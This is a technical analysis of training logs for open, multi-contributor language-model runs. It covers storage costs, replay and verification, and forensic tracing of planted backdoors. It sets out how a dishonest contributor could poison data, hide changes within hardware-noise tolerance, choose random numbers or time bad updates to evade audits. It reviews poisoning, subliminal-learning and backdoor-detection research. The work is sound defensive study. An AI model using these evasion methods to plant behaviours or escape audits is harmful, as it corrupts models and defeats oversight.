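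Keeping the compressed updates for a year would add less than 1% to the cost of training in the example run. Keeping them uncompressed could add up to about 60%, and keeping every optimizer state for a year could cost more than twice as much as the training itself. These comparisons use a training cost estimated from INTELLECT-1, which took about 46 minutes for a round of 100 steps and a merge, with eight H100 GPUs per participant. At that pace, the example run would take 32 days and about 123,000 GPU-hours. Cruz gives a price of $1.25 per hour for an older A100, and an H100 presumably costs more, so the training would cost at least $150,000.

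Based on figures from Lidin and colleagues, Covenant-72B merged roughly 93,000 updates of about 2 GB each, or 180 TB in total. Storing all of them would cost about $44,000 per year at the assumed price. At Cruz's price of $50 per hour for each machine, the training would have cost around $1.6 million, so a year of storage would cost just under 3% of that.

Storing the training text for Covenant-72B takes about 4.4 TB, roughly as much as the checkpoints in the example. The run used about 1.1 trillion tokens, each stored in 4 bytes because the vocabulary is too large for 2-byte token IDs. A list of document numbers is useless without the documents, so an organiser who relies on somebody else's public dataset should keep a copy in case it changes or disappears.

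### Recomputing instead of storing

If the log has every update and the seed for the starting weights, the shared checkpoints aren't strictly necessary, because anyone can rebuild them by repeating the merges. But rebuilding the final weights this way would mean reading all 400 TB. With a checkpoint every 10 rounds, a verifier never has to read more than nine rounds of updates, which is 3.6 TB uncompressed or 36 GB compressed. Keeping the checkpoints costs $960 per year, which seems well worth it.

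The optimizer state is harder to handle, because 1.6 PB is too much to keep. Suppose a verifier wants to re-run contributor 7's round 418 and nobody saved the state. The verifier can rebuild the shared weights at the start of every earlier round, so it doesn't have to replay the other contributors. But it does have to replay contributor 7's first 41,700 steps to check the next 100. Saving the state every 10 rounds limits the extra replay to 900 steps.

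Resetting the optimizer state at the start of each round would remove the problem, because the verifier could then start with empty averages, as the contributor did. But every round would begin without information about recent gradients, which might slow the training, especially if rounds are as short as Covenant-72B's 30 steps.

A verifier who accepts a tolerance may have a third option, because the averages fade quickly. With the settings that Lidin and colleagues used, AdamW multiplies the old value of one average by 0.9 at every step and that of the other by 0.95. After 300 steps, almost nothing of the old values is left:

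$$0.95^{300} \approx 0.0000002$$

The verifier could start contributor 7 with empty averages in round 415, replay three rounds as a warm-up, and then check round 418. That takes 400 steps instead of 41,800. The resulting state would be approximate, because the first warm-up steps produce slightly wrong weights and therefore slightly wrong gradients. The verifier couldn't check for a bit-for-bit match, and an organiser would need to test how much tolerance the check requires.

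Compression brings back some of the difficulty. Covenant-72B's contributors carried their unsent changes over to the next round at 95% of their size. A change that stays unsent keeps 60% of its size after 10 rounds and takes about 90 rounds to fall to 1%, so a short warm-up wouldn't be enough. Saving the unsent changes at 32-bit precision every round would take another 800 TB of storage.

### A log of 32 bytes per batch

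*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested how small a log can be if the verifier recomputes everything else. Its log has one 32-byte entry per batch, containing the batch's random seed, the learning rate, the step number, a short code for checking the list of examples, and a few bytes for the batch's length and for detecting damage. A separate file lists the examples in order.

For a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, the two files took 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for a single checkpoint of weights and optimizer state. Replaying the log from its starting checkpoint reproduced every weight and the whole optimizer state bit for bit. The same was true for two smaller models, and across all three the log took between 0.02% and 0.2% as much space as one checkpoint.

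The replay took 3,192 seconds and the original training took 3,183, so a log this small saves storage but not computation. The runs were short stretches of further training on a single GPU, and the replay used the same type of GPU and the same software. An open run with mixed hardware would also need something like the reproducible arithmetic of OPEN-1B.

For the example run, two million 32-byte entries would take 64 MB, or about 3 GB with the list of training examples. Since each contributor's training depends on the merged weights, replaying the run from this log alone would mean redoing everyone's work and assuming that everyone had followed the rules. If contributor 7 tampered with an update, an honest replay would diverge from the real run at that round, and nobody could reproduce the rest of the run without the saved update. A minimal log therefore suits a developer who trusts all of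 its own machines much better than it suits an open run, where the updates are the only thing that can't be recomputed.

Such a log also needs a published commitment. As Abdullah X acknowledges, its operator could otherwise change a file and its recorded hash together.

### Hours or years

Different checks need the records for very different lengths of time. grail's validators no longer need an answer one window after its author submits it. Nguyen and colleagues' scheme has the trainer delete every segment that the draw didn't pick. Both are sensible ways to decide whether to accept work during training.

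An inquiry into a planted behaviour may start long after training, for example if someone discovers a year after the example run that the model misbehaves on a certain phrase. Nobody knows in advance which of the 20,000 updates will matter, and a random check has probably missed most of those that do. If the organiser kept only the 5% of updates that were checked, there is about a 1 in 10 trillion chance that all 10 bad updates were kept, and a 60% chance that none were.

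The oldest checkpoints turn out to be especially important. Abdullah X worked out how much of a run has to be repeated in order to leave out $m$ randomly placed items, starting from a checkpoint just before the first one. On average, the share is approximately

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

On average, half of the run comes after any one item. For contributor 7's 10 bad rounds, 91% of the run comes after the first, which falls on average around round 91. An organiser who deletes the oldest checkpoints first to save money would leave investigators with no checkpoint from before the bad data.

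Given these costs, it seems sensible to keep some records much longer than others. Hashes of all 20,000 updates take under 1 MB and can stay online indefinitely. A project can't use them to restore a lost update, but it can use them to check that an old copy is genuine. The compressed updates and shared checkpoints together cost about $1,900 per year to store, so even a small project could keep them for several years. It only needs to keep the optimizer states until the spot-checks are over. Ten rounds of optimizer states take 16 TB and cover just under eight hours of training.

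Contributors would have to store those states themselves, because uploading 80 GB over a 100-megabit connection takes 1.8 hours, longer than a round. They could publish a hash of the state after each round and hand over the file only if the draw picks them.

Somebody also has to be responsible for the archive. An obvious improvement on Covenant-72B's arrangement is for the organiser to copy each admitted update into storage that the update's author can't delete, and for at least one independent group to keep a second copy. If only the organiser has the archive, it can lose or withhold updates that embarrass it, and the published hashes will show only that something is missing.

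### When the law requires deletion

Keeping everything can also conflict with the rights of people whose personal data is in the records. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have their personal data erased. Training text from the web contains a lot of personal data, and the log that lists this text may contain personal data too.

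Abdullah X built the 32-byte log for requests to delete training text. The developer deletes the text, puts in a dummy passage that has no effect on the loss, and replays the training with all the other batches, seeds and learning rates unchanged. In one test, a replay that left out 5% of the examples matched a separate run with the same omissions bit for bit. But a replay produces the model as it would have been without the text, so it can't confirm the original checkpoint. Reproducing that checkpoint requires the deleted text.

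In the example run, each erased document makes at least one contributor's update impossible to re-run. If the organiser has kept the updates, the loss is limited to those re-runs, because anyone can still repeat the merge and check the following rounds. If the updates are gone too, no one can repeat that merge, and later rounds can be checked only by starting from a saved checkpoint.

A dishonest contributor could exploit this by tampering with an update and then having someone request the erasure of a document in that update's batch. The organiser could guard against this by re-running the affected update before deleting the text, and publishing the result. This would take 100 training steps per request, plus the work of recovering the optimizer state.

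Abdullah X warns that keeping an example's identifier may break a deletion policy if the identifier contains a name or other sensitive detail, and suggests replacing it with a code that only the holder of a secret key can link to the record. This has to happen before the run starts, because an organiser can delete a name from its own files but not from a public blockchain. Experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that traces of deleted text may also remain in the saved updates and checkpoints.

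## Would an honest log reveal a planted behaviour?

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to catch people who want to avoid the computation that training requires, but contributor 7 is willing to do it. Fang and colleagues point out that the original definition of a spoof requires it to take less computation than training, so the log of a carefully backdoored run wouldn't count as a spoof. Proof-of-training-data drops that condition, but Choi and colleagues aimed their tests at large misreports, and someone can plant a behaviour with a tiny share of the data.

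A contributor or organiser who is willing to pay for every step has roughly four ways to plant a behaviour:

| Method | Does it pass a re-run? | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents in the declared data | Yes | The documents |
| An update that doesn't come from the declared data | No | An update that nobody can reproduce |
| A change smaller than the tolerance | Only if the verifier allows a tolerance | A difference that looks like hardware noise |
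| Chosen random numbers | Yes, unless the rules fix where the numbers come from | Numbers that look random |

### Poisoned documents in the declared data

If the declared data already contain poisoned documents, every step still reproduces.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how few poisoned documents it takes to plant a behaviour in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models,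 the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share in tests of two behaviours less crude than gibberish. The trigger made a model switch from English to German in one test and comply with harmful requests in the other. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so the effect of poison from early in a run may fade.

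With 192 examples per batch, the contributors in the example run train on 384 million examples. If 250 of these are poisoned, they end up in about 250 of the 20,000 updates, or roughly a dozen per contributor.

The log leads to the poisoned documents, and anyone who knows the trigger phrase can search for it. Without the phrase, finding them is much harder. Even a filter that caught every poisoned example and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the clean ones would flag about 384,000 clean examples, or roughly 1,500 for every poisoned one.

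A trigger can also be broader than a phrase. If a backdoor responds to a writing style, blocking individual inputs won't stop it, and the defender has to work out the whole condition. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this is possible when the condition entered training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The defender takes a set $S$ of inputs labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger" and repeats the attacker's own training procedure:

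$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

Here $B$ indicates whether the resulting model misbehaves on input $x$. If the attacker's backdoor is wrong on at most 5% of triggers and 5% of other inputs, the defender's copy should do equally well with the same number of examples. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to plant a condition that is too hard for anyone else to learn. In experiments on four language models, the defender failed to learn a condition built on a hard cryptographic problem, but the attacker couldn't plant it either.

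The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples. A log preserves the attacker's examples, but somebody still has to pick them out of the other 384 million. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover backdoors planted through direct changes to the weights or through the training randomness.

### Data that look harmless

Someone reading the logged data can miss a planted behaviour even if they look at the right documents. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarizes the experiment. A model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a copy of the same model trained on them then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. Models that the researchers had trained to behave badly also passed on that behaviour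 through numbers.

Gisler and colleagues got a similar result with ordinary sentences. They told a model to love dolphins, had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and kept only the faithful paraphrases. A copy trained on these chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a neutral model. The effect was almost as large when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried, but an auditor reading the datasets for those two would have found only accurate paraphrases.

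Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they trained a small adapter but not when they trained all the weights. It also usually weakened or disappeared when they tested the model with background instructions that differed from those used in training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two model families. An open run that trains every weight from scratch on text from many sources therefore seems fairly safe from the original effect.

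A variant described in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is harder to dismiss. The researchers had a model answer everyday questions briefly while secretly favouring a target such as the United Kingdom, then removed every answer that hinted at the target. Other models trained on the remaining answers, including models from different developers, also came to favour the target. None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped this, including one that used a judge model that was given an exact description of the attack and one that rewrote every answer.

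Unlike the 250-document attack, Phantom Transfer depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. It worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. A few hundred such answers would probably not affect the example run. The risk is much greater in a run that fine-tunes a model on a small dataset written mostly by another model.

An investigator can use gradients, rather than reading the data, to estimate how much each example contributed to a trait. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three such methods on three models. For one model's preference for dogs, training on the 30% of examples that the best method ranked highest reproduced the full effect. The same method worked less well for a preference for elephants, and on another model, ranking whole examples achieved almost nothing.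 The researchers also knew which trait to look for, but an auditor of an open run wouldn't. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports more success with a method called STIFLE, which identifies and prevents the transfer without harming the model's performance on its task.

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated them. For text written by a model, the log would have to record the text, which model wrote it and the instructions that model was given.

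### Updates that don't match the declared data

Contributor 7 could instead train on hidden text, or edit the weights directly, and declare that it used its assigned text. Re-running any of the 10 bad updates would expose this, and verifiers who check 5% of submissions have a 40% chance of re-running at least one.

Tests of usefulness are a poor substitute because they can miss a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant who holds only some of a model's layers can plant one without touching the data, while barely changing the loss on ordinary text.

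Choi and colleagues state that their memorization tests don't address small additions of data and so can't yet detect inserted backdoors either. The smallest addition they tried was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents from the poisoning study contain 420,000 tokens in total, nearly 60 times fewer.

*PoTS* describes a faster re-run designed to catch this kind of cheating. The auditor starts from the same weights as the trainer and uses the declared batch, but recomputes the update only for the model's last layers. This takes about a third as long as a training step, so the auditor can check more steps. In tests on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, the method reliably detected secretly poisoned batches, but at least 10% of each batch was poisoned. One poisoned document in a batch of 192 is only about 0.5%. The auditor compares only the recomputed layers, so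 a direct edit to an earlier layer would pass unless the auditor extended the check to that layer.

A false update is better evidence than a poisoned document because nobody has to judge whether the update looks suspicious. If the organiser keeps the update, the data and the optimizer state, anyone can show years later that the declared training doesn't produce that update.

An update that fails a re-run doesn't necessarily contain a backdoor. A faulty memory chip or the wrong software version could also cause the failure, or contributor 7 may have skipped some work. To find out what the update did, investigators have to test the model's behaviour.

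### Changes smaller than the tolerance

Contributor 7 can also hide small changes within the tolerance for hardware noise, like the attacker in *OVIG*. Choi and colleagues list such changes as another way to insert a backdoor that their tests can't detect.

The tampering does leave a trace, though a single check is unlikely to find it. Suppose the noise in each update has length 1 and points in a random direction, and contributor 7 adds a push of length 0.1 that always points the same way. The push increases the reproduction error of one update by only about 0.5%. But pushes in the same direction add up faster than random noise. Over $n$ updates, they total

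$$0.1\,n \quad \text{compared with about} \quad \sqrt{n} \text{ for the noise}$$

After 1,000 updates, the pushes total 100 and the noise about 32. A verifier who re-ran all of contributor 7's updates and added up the differences could therefore notice a steady push. This check takes 5% of the run's computation for each contributor checked. It could raise a false alarm if a chip's rounding errors tend to lean in one direction. Contributor 7 could also make the push harder to find by varying its direction.

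Exact replay is a much simpler solution because it leaves no tolerance within which a trainer could hide a change. Srivastava and colleagues describe a company that pays someone to train a model for students and later suspects that the trainer added a political backdoor. With exact replay, an auditor wouldn't have to argue about whether a difference was noise.

### Backdoors hidden in the random numbers

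A trainer can use the correct data, follow the correct algorithm and still plant a backdoor, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved for some simple networks. Their main example is a classifier with one hidden layer, which answers yes or no according to the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

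where $x$ is the input and $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. The trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and leaves them alone. Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$.

The dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and so flips the answer. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from honest random ones, even with access to the finished weights, the training data and the random numbers themselves.

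A log that merely records the random numbers does not protect against a planted backdoor, because the numbers would pass the statistical test that Jia and colleagues apply to initial weights, and a re-run would reproduce the model with its backdoor.

The proof covers only this type of network and a similar one with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, a common kind of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. In both, the first layer's weights stay as the trainer drew them. Training a language model changes every layer thousands of times, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial weights could survive that. They also constructed a backdoor that survives further training, but it requires adding extra components to the network, which re-running the declared training wouldn't produce.

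The remedy is to control where the random numbers come from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply them, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. A public seed released only after the organiser has committed to the data and code works in much the same way, because nobody can choose the individual numbers.

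In the example run, the organiser draws the initial weights, so mainly a dishonest organiser could use this method. A fresh public seed for each contributor and round would also determine contributor 7's smaller random choices, such as the order of its batches.

### What a log makes harder

If the organiser fixes the data and the source of randomness in advance, and all the contributors use software that gives exactly the same result each time, Contributor 7 has to either put its poison into data that others can inspect or submit an update that won't match when somebody re-runs it. This improves on a run with no log, where it could do either without leaving usable evidence.

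If a user discovered a year later that the model misbehaves on a certain phrase, investigators without a log would have little to examine besides the weights. With a log, they could search the training text for the phrase and list the updates that trained on it. If the search found nothing, they would have a reason to spend more on re-running updates, although the cause could also be poisoned data that looks normal as text.

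The prospect of such an inquiry may deter some attackers. Choi and colleagues assume a prover who lies only when it expects to get away with it. If contributor 7 gains $G$ from an undetected backdoor and loses $L$ when someone catches it, a 40% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average when

$$0.4\,L > 0.6\,G, \quad \text{so} \quad L > 1.5\,G$$

An archive that stays checkable for years increases the chance of detection beyond that of the checks made during training.

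Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, make the strongest experimental case for occasional checks. They simulated 100 trainers taking turns to train a small image classifier, with half of them trying to plant a backdoor. Honest training tended to remove the backdoor, but the attackers kept restoring it, and it worked on 99.5% of triggered images. They then added random audits of 10% of the steps, which caught 90% of the bad updates examined. Each time an audit caught a trainer, the organiser cut that trainer's selection weight by a fifth. The backdoor's success rate fell to 7.2%, and the audits added less than 3% to the running time.

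Those attackers cheated often enough for the penalties to add up. The same audits would catch on average about one of contributor 7's 10 bad updates, and one penalty would hardly slow it down. The defence also assumes that attackers don't know when training will end. If an organiser publishes the schedule, contributor 7 can save its bad updates for the last few rounds, when little honest training remains to undo them.

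An organiser could impose a harsher penalty, such as a permanent ban or the loss of a large deposit. A ban has little effect on someone who can rejoin under a new key, so a run open to strangers would probably have to rely mainly on the deposit.

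## Could the log identify who planted it?

An organiser who wants to keep the deposit of whoever planted a behaviour first has to work out who that was. Suppose a user of the finished model has reported a prompt containing a certain phrase, together with the harmful answer that the model gives. During training, verifiers had to look for anything unusual in 20,000 updates. With this example, investigators can measure how each update affected one particular answer. They would work in roughly four steps:

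1. Score each logged update or training document by how far it pushed the model towards the harmful answer.
2. Group the scores and pick out the suspicious ones.
3. Replay the run without the suspect's work and see whether the behaviour disappears.
4. Link the suspect record to a person or organisation.

Before any of this, they can run the prompt on the 100 shared checkpoints. If the harmful answer is rare at round 410 and common at round 450, they have to score 800 updates instead of 20,000. If it becomes common gradually, they have to score all of them.

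### Scoring by the effect on one answer

The scores use the loss on the harmful answer, which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. Training on a document moves the weights against that document's gradient. If the harmful example has a similar gradient, the same move also makes the harmful answer more likely. TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up this effect over a set $T$ of saved checkpoints. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, a system for tracing poison to the owners of hidden datasets, build on this sum:

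$$I(z, \hat{z}) = \sum_{t \in T} \eta_t \, \langle \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z),\ \nabla \ell(\theta_t; \hat{z}) \rangle$$

Here $z$ is a training document, $\hat{z}$ is the harmful example, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at checkpoint $t$. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradients are $(2, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and the learning rate is 0.01. Their dot product is $6 - 1 = 5$, so one training step on the document lowers the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.05. A variant called GAS divides each dot product by the lengths of the two gradients. This helps because a model that has already learned a poisoned document well has a small gradient on it.

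Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, score contributors instead of documents. (Yuqi Jia, the lead author, is not the Jia of *Proof-of-Learning*.) Their method, FLForensics, has the server save the shared weights and every contributor's update, by default in every tenth round. Contributor $i$ then gets the score

$$s_i = -\sum_{t \in \Omega} \alpha_t \, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)}$$

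where $\Omega$ is the set of saved rounds, $w_t$ the shared weights, $g_t^{(i)}$ the contributor's update, $\alpha_t$ the learning rate for merging, and $\ell(x, y; w_t)$ the loss on the harmful answer $y$ to the input $x$. A positive score means that the contributor's updates made the harmful answer more likely. The method scales every update to the same length first.

This score alone produces false accusations. Suppose an attacker makes an image classifier answer "cat" whenever a trigger appears. An honest contributor with mostly cat pictures also pushes the model towards "cat", including on triggered images. FLForensics therefore computes a second score, $s'_i$, for the answer "cat" on an image of random noise. The honest contributor should score high on both, and the attacker only on the first.

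A clustering program then groups contributors with similar pairs of scores. The method treats clusters with a positive average $s$ as suspicious and accuses those whose ratio of $s'$ to $s$ is no higher than the ratio for all suspicious clusters combined. It applies the same threshold to each contributor who fits into no cluster.

### How well FLForensics works

Jia, Fang and colleagues proved that an attacker's first score is at least as high as that of an honest contributor with little data of the target class, and that the gap $s' - s$ is never larger for an attacker than for an honest contributor. The proofs assume that the loss is linear near each saved model, that everyone takes part in every saved round, and that the second score uses a real input. They also assume that in each of those rounds every attacker's update favours the harmful answer at least as strongly as every honest update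 does. This last assumption is close to the result itself, and contributor 7 would violate it in most of its 990 honest rounds.

The researchers acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in practice, so they also tested the method on four image datasets and one of tweets. In each test, a fifth of the contributors attacked in every round. The Scaling and ALIE attacks both plant a trigger, but ALIE also shapes the updates to avoid suspicion. The Edge attack mislabels unusual inputs and needs no trigger. The table gives the number of honest contributors accused, followed by the number of attackers missed:

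| Dataset | Contributors | Scaling | ALIE | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| MNIST | 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 100 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Having an example makes a big difference to accuracy. In the ALIE test on CIFAR-10, a method that looks for inconsistent updates during training misjudged all 100 contributors, while FLForensics, which uses an example, misjudged none. Without its second score, FLForensics would have accused 9 or 10 honest contributors in each CIFAR-10 test.

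Saving fewer rounds reduced accuracy only slightly. With the Scaling attack on CIFAR-10, the method made no mistakes with 150 or 50 saved rounds out of 1,500. With 10, it wrongly accused 3 of the 80 honest contributors but still caught every attacker. The 150 rounds took up 15 GB.

Attackers who cheated less often were harder to trace:

| When attackers cheated | Honest contributors accused | Attackers missed | Triggered images misclassified |
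|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Each round with 50% probability | 1.3% | 10% | 55% |
| Each round with 20% probability | 1.3% | 35% | 20% |
| Every tenth round | 12.5% | 0% | 12% |

Jia, Fang and colleagues conclude that an attack rare enough to escape FLForensics barely works. That holds for these attacks on small classifiers, but may not for language models, where 250 poisoned documents planted a behaviour among billions of tokens of clean text.

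FLForensics would need some changes for the example run:

- **Saved rounds.** Contributor 7 cheats in 10 rounds out of 1,000. If the organiser saved every tenth round, there would be a 35% chance of saving none of the bad updates. Keeping all the compressed updates avoids this.
- **Clusters.** The smallest permitted cluster has seven members, so a lone attacker could appear only as an outlier. The published rule for outliers doesn't check that $s$ is positive, so it could accuse someone who made the harmful answer less likely.
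- **The threshold.** The threshold is a weighted average of the suspicious clusters' own ratios, so at least one cluster always falls at or below it. If any cluster is suspicious, the method accuses somebody. When a trigger was too small to work, it accused 10 honest contributors and missed all 20 attackers.

A separate check can reduce the last problem. If $s$ and $s'$ are similar in every suspicious cluster, the error probably didn't come from an attack. The check correctly classified 48 of 50 planted errors and 49 of 50 ordinary ones.

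Scoring takes little computation. In the example run, investigators compute the gradient of the harmful example at the start of each of the 1,000 rounds and compare it with that round's updates. Computing all 1,000 gradients takes about as much work as five training steps. The comparison gives a straight-line estimate of each update's effect on the loss, which may be poor because an update covers 100 steps. Investigators could instead add one twentieth of each update to that round's shared weights and measure the loss on the harmful answer before and after. This takes about 21,000 loss measurements, or as much computation as 36 of the run's two million training steps.

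### Tracing the behaviour to documents

If the suspicious updates came from honest training on poisoned data, the next task is to find the data. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, do this by discarding innocent examples until only the poison is left:

1. Estimate how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot each training example.
2. Split the examples into two clusters according to these changes.
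3. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster by training it to give every answer equal probability on those examples, while keeping its performance on the rest.
4. If the harmful answer is still at least as likely, discard that cluster as innocent and split the remainder again.

In one test, the loss on the wrong answer was 0.09, or a probability of about 91%. The loss fell to 0.02 after the model forgot an innocent cluster, and rose to 6.91, or a probability of about 0.1%, after it forgot a poisoned one. Working with groups helps because a single poisoned example usually has little effect. Influence functions, an older way of scoring examples one at a time, reached less than 69% precision and recall on a simple backdoor in CIFAR-10. On the much larger ImageNet, the computation hadn't finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

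Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering images and malware. Their precision, the share of identified examples that were in fact poisoned, was between 98.4% and 99.8%, and they found 96.8% to 99.9% of the poisoned examples. Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours. They also let attackers add "helper" images to blur the boundary between poisoned and clean data. With 10,000 helpers, precision in one test fell to 94%, but the attack's success rate also fell, from almost 100% to 21%.

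Jia, Fang and colleagues later got much worse results from the same method on a version of CIFAR-10 with many more images in some classes than in others. The method found all the poisoned images but also flagged 19% of the clean ones. Since only 10% of the images were poisoned, just 37% of the flagged images were poisoned. Web text is also very uneven, so investigators should expect false alarms.

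In the example run, even the first pass over all 384 million training examples would take about a third of the original computation. It makes more sense to score the updates first, then search the 19,200 examples behind each suspicious one. This works only if the organiser fixed the data order in advance, since otherwise a contributor could substitute forged batches.

### Following the effect through later training

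TracIn adds up immediate effects. It gives a bad update the same credit whether later training erases the effect or strengthens it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, include the later effects by differentiating through the whole training run. Give every training example a weight $w_i$, equal to 1 if the example is in the run and 0 if it isn't, and let $f(w)$ be the model's final loss on the harmful answer. Then

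$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \nabla f(\mathbf{1})^{\top}(w - \mathbf{1})$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ means that every example is present. The gradient $\nabla f(\mathbf{1})$ is the *metagradient*. Once investigators have it, they can estimate the effect of leaving out any set of examples by adding up the relevant entries. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), these estimates come very close to what happens when someone really removes the data.

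The method fixes the initial weights and data order, so its results apply to one particular run rather than an average of possible runs, which suits an investigation well. The program REPLAY computes the metagradient by working backwards through training. *GUILD* (2026), which uses REPLAY to choose training data for robots, describes how it saves only a few checkpoints and rebuilds the models between them by repeating the training. A good training log contains everything needed to do this.

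Estimates of the compute required vary. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* puts it close to that of training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) gives $T + T \log T$ training steps for a run of $T$ steps. With 100,000 steps and a base-2 logarithm, that is about 18 times the original run, though an archive with many saved states should reduce the number of repeated steps.

REPLAY also needs smooth training, in which a tiny change to the data causes only a tiny change to the result. *MathaMAGICal* reports that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe. Compression like Covenant-72B's could be a problem, because a tiny change can alter which values a contributor sends. If contributor 7 trained on hidden text, the declared examples are unrelated to its real update, and investigators would have to give weights to the updates instead of to the examples.

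Approximations that need less compute have been applied to much larger models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights, while FLForensics used networks no larger than ResNet-50. But the Anthropic researchers were studying which documents shaped a model's answers, which is easier than proving who planted a behaviour.

### Replaying the run without the suspect

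The most direct test is to retrain the model without contributor 7. The other 19 contributors' later updates would have to be recomputed because they build on contributor 7's work, so deleting its updates from the log and averaging the rest would not be enough.

A full replay reruns 100,000 steps for each of 19 contributors, which is 95% of the original computation. At the earlier price, that costs at least $145,000. If the first bad update came in round 91, investigators can start from the checkpoint at round 90, but they still need 86% of the original computation. Testing all 20 contributors with full replays would cost nearly $3 million, so it is cheaper to score the updates first and replay only for the main suspect.

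Leaving out contributor 7 also removes its 990 honest updates and a twentieth of the data. A cleaner experiment replaces the 10 bad updates with the ones contributor 7 would have submitted if it had trained honestly on its assigned text. If the harmful answer disappears, the tampering is a much more likely cause than the loss of data.

The replay also needs a control, because small changes early in training lead to very different final weights. Suppose the original model gives the harmful answer to 90% of prompts containing the phrase, and the replay without contributor 7 gives it to 2%. This would be strong evidence against contributor 7 if a replay without contributor 12 still gave it to 88%, but weak evidence if that replay also gave it to 2%.

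Jia, Fang and colleagues retrained one model without the contributors they had accused. The attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly. Two of the 20 attackers had escaped detection and took part in the retraining, which may explain some of the remaining 5.6%.

### When several contributors share the work

Removing one contributor at a time is a bad way to find out who planted a behaviour if two of them did. Suppose contributors 7 and 12 each secretly train on 250 poisoned documents, and 250 are enough to plant the behaviour. Removing either one's documents leaves the behaviour in place, so both look innocent. If each trains on only 125, removing either one's documents may make the behaviour disappear, so each looks like the sole culprit.

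Rose and colleagues proved a version of this problem for idealized training. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ be the clean and poisoned data, and let $\Theta_c$ and $\Theta_p$ be the sets of models that fit each of them best. If at least one model belongs to both sets, then for every mixture with $0 < \alpha < 1$,

$$\arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}\big(\theta;\ \alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)\mu_p\big) = \Theta_c \cap \Theta_p$$

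The right-hand side doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so the best models are the same as long as any poison remains. The amount of poison does matter in practice, because real training stops before it reaches a perfect fit. But the theorem shows why a more careful replay wouldn't solve the problem.

Investigators could remove contributors in pairs, but 20 contributors form 190 pairs and many more groups of three or more. A single metagradient gives an estimate for every group, but it does this by adding up the members' individual effects. If two contributors each supplied enough poison to work alone, both individual effects may be close to zero, and so would their sum.

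Gradient scores avoid this trap, because a document's score at a given checkpoint doesn't depend on how many copies exist elsewhere. UTrace scores every example and averages the 32 highest for each data owner, which keeps a few poisoned examples from getting lost among thousands of clean ones. Rose and colleagues divided the same poison among one to four of 10 owners, then compared UTrace with a method that makes the model approximately forget each owner's data. They set the thresholds for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and these are the shares of dishonest owners identified:

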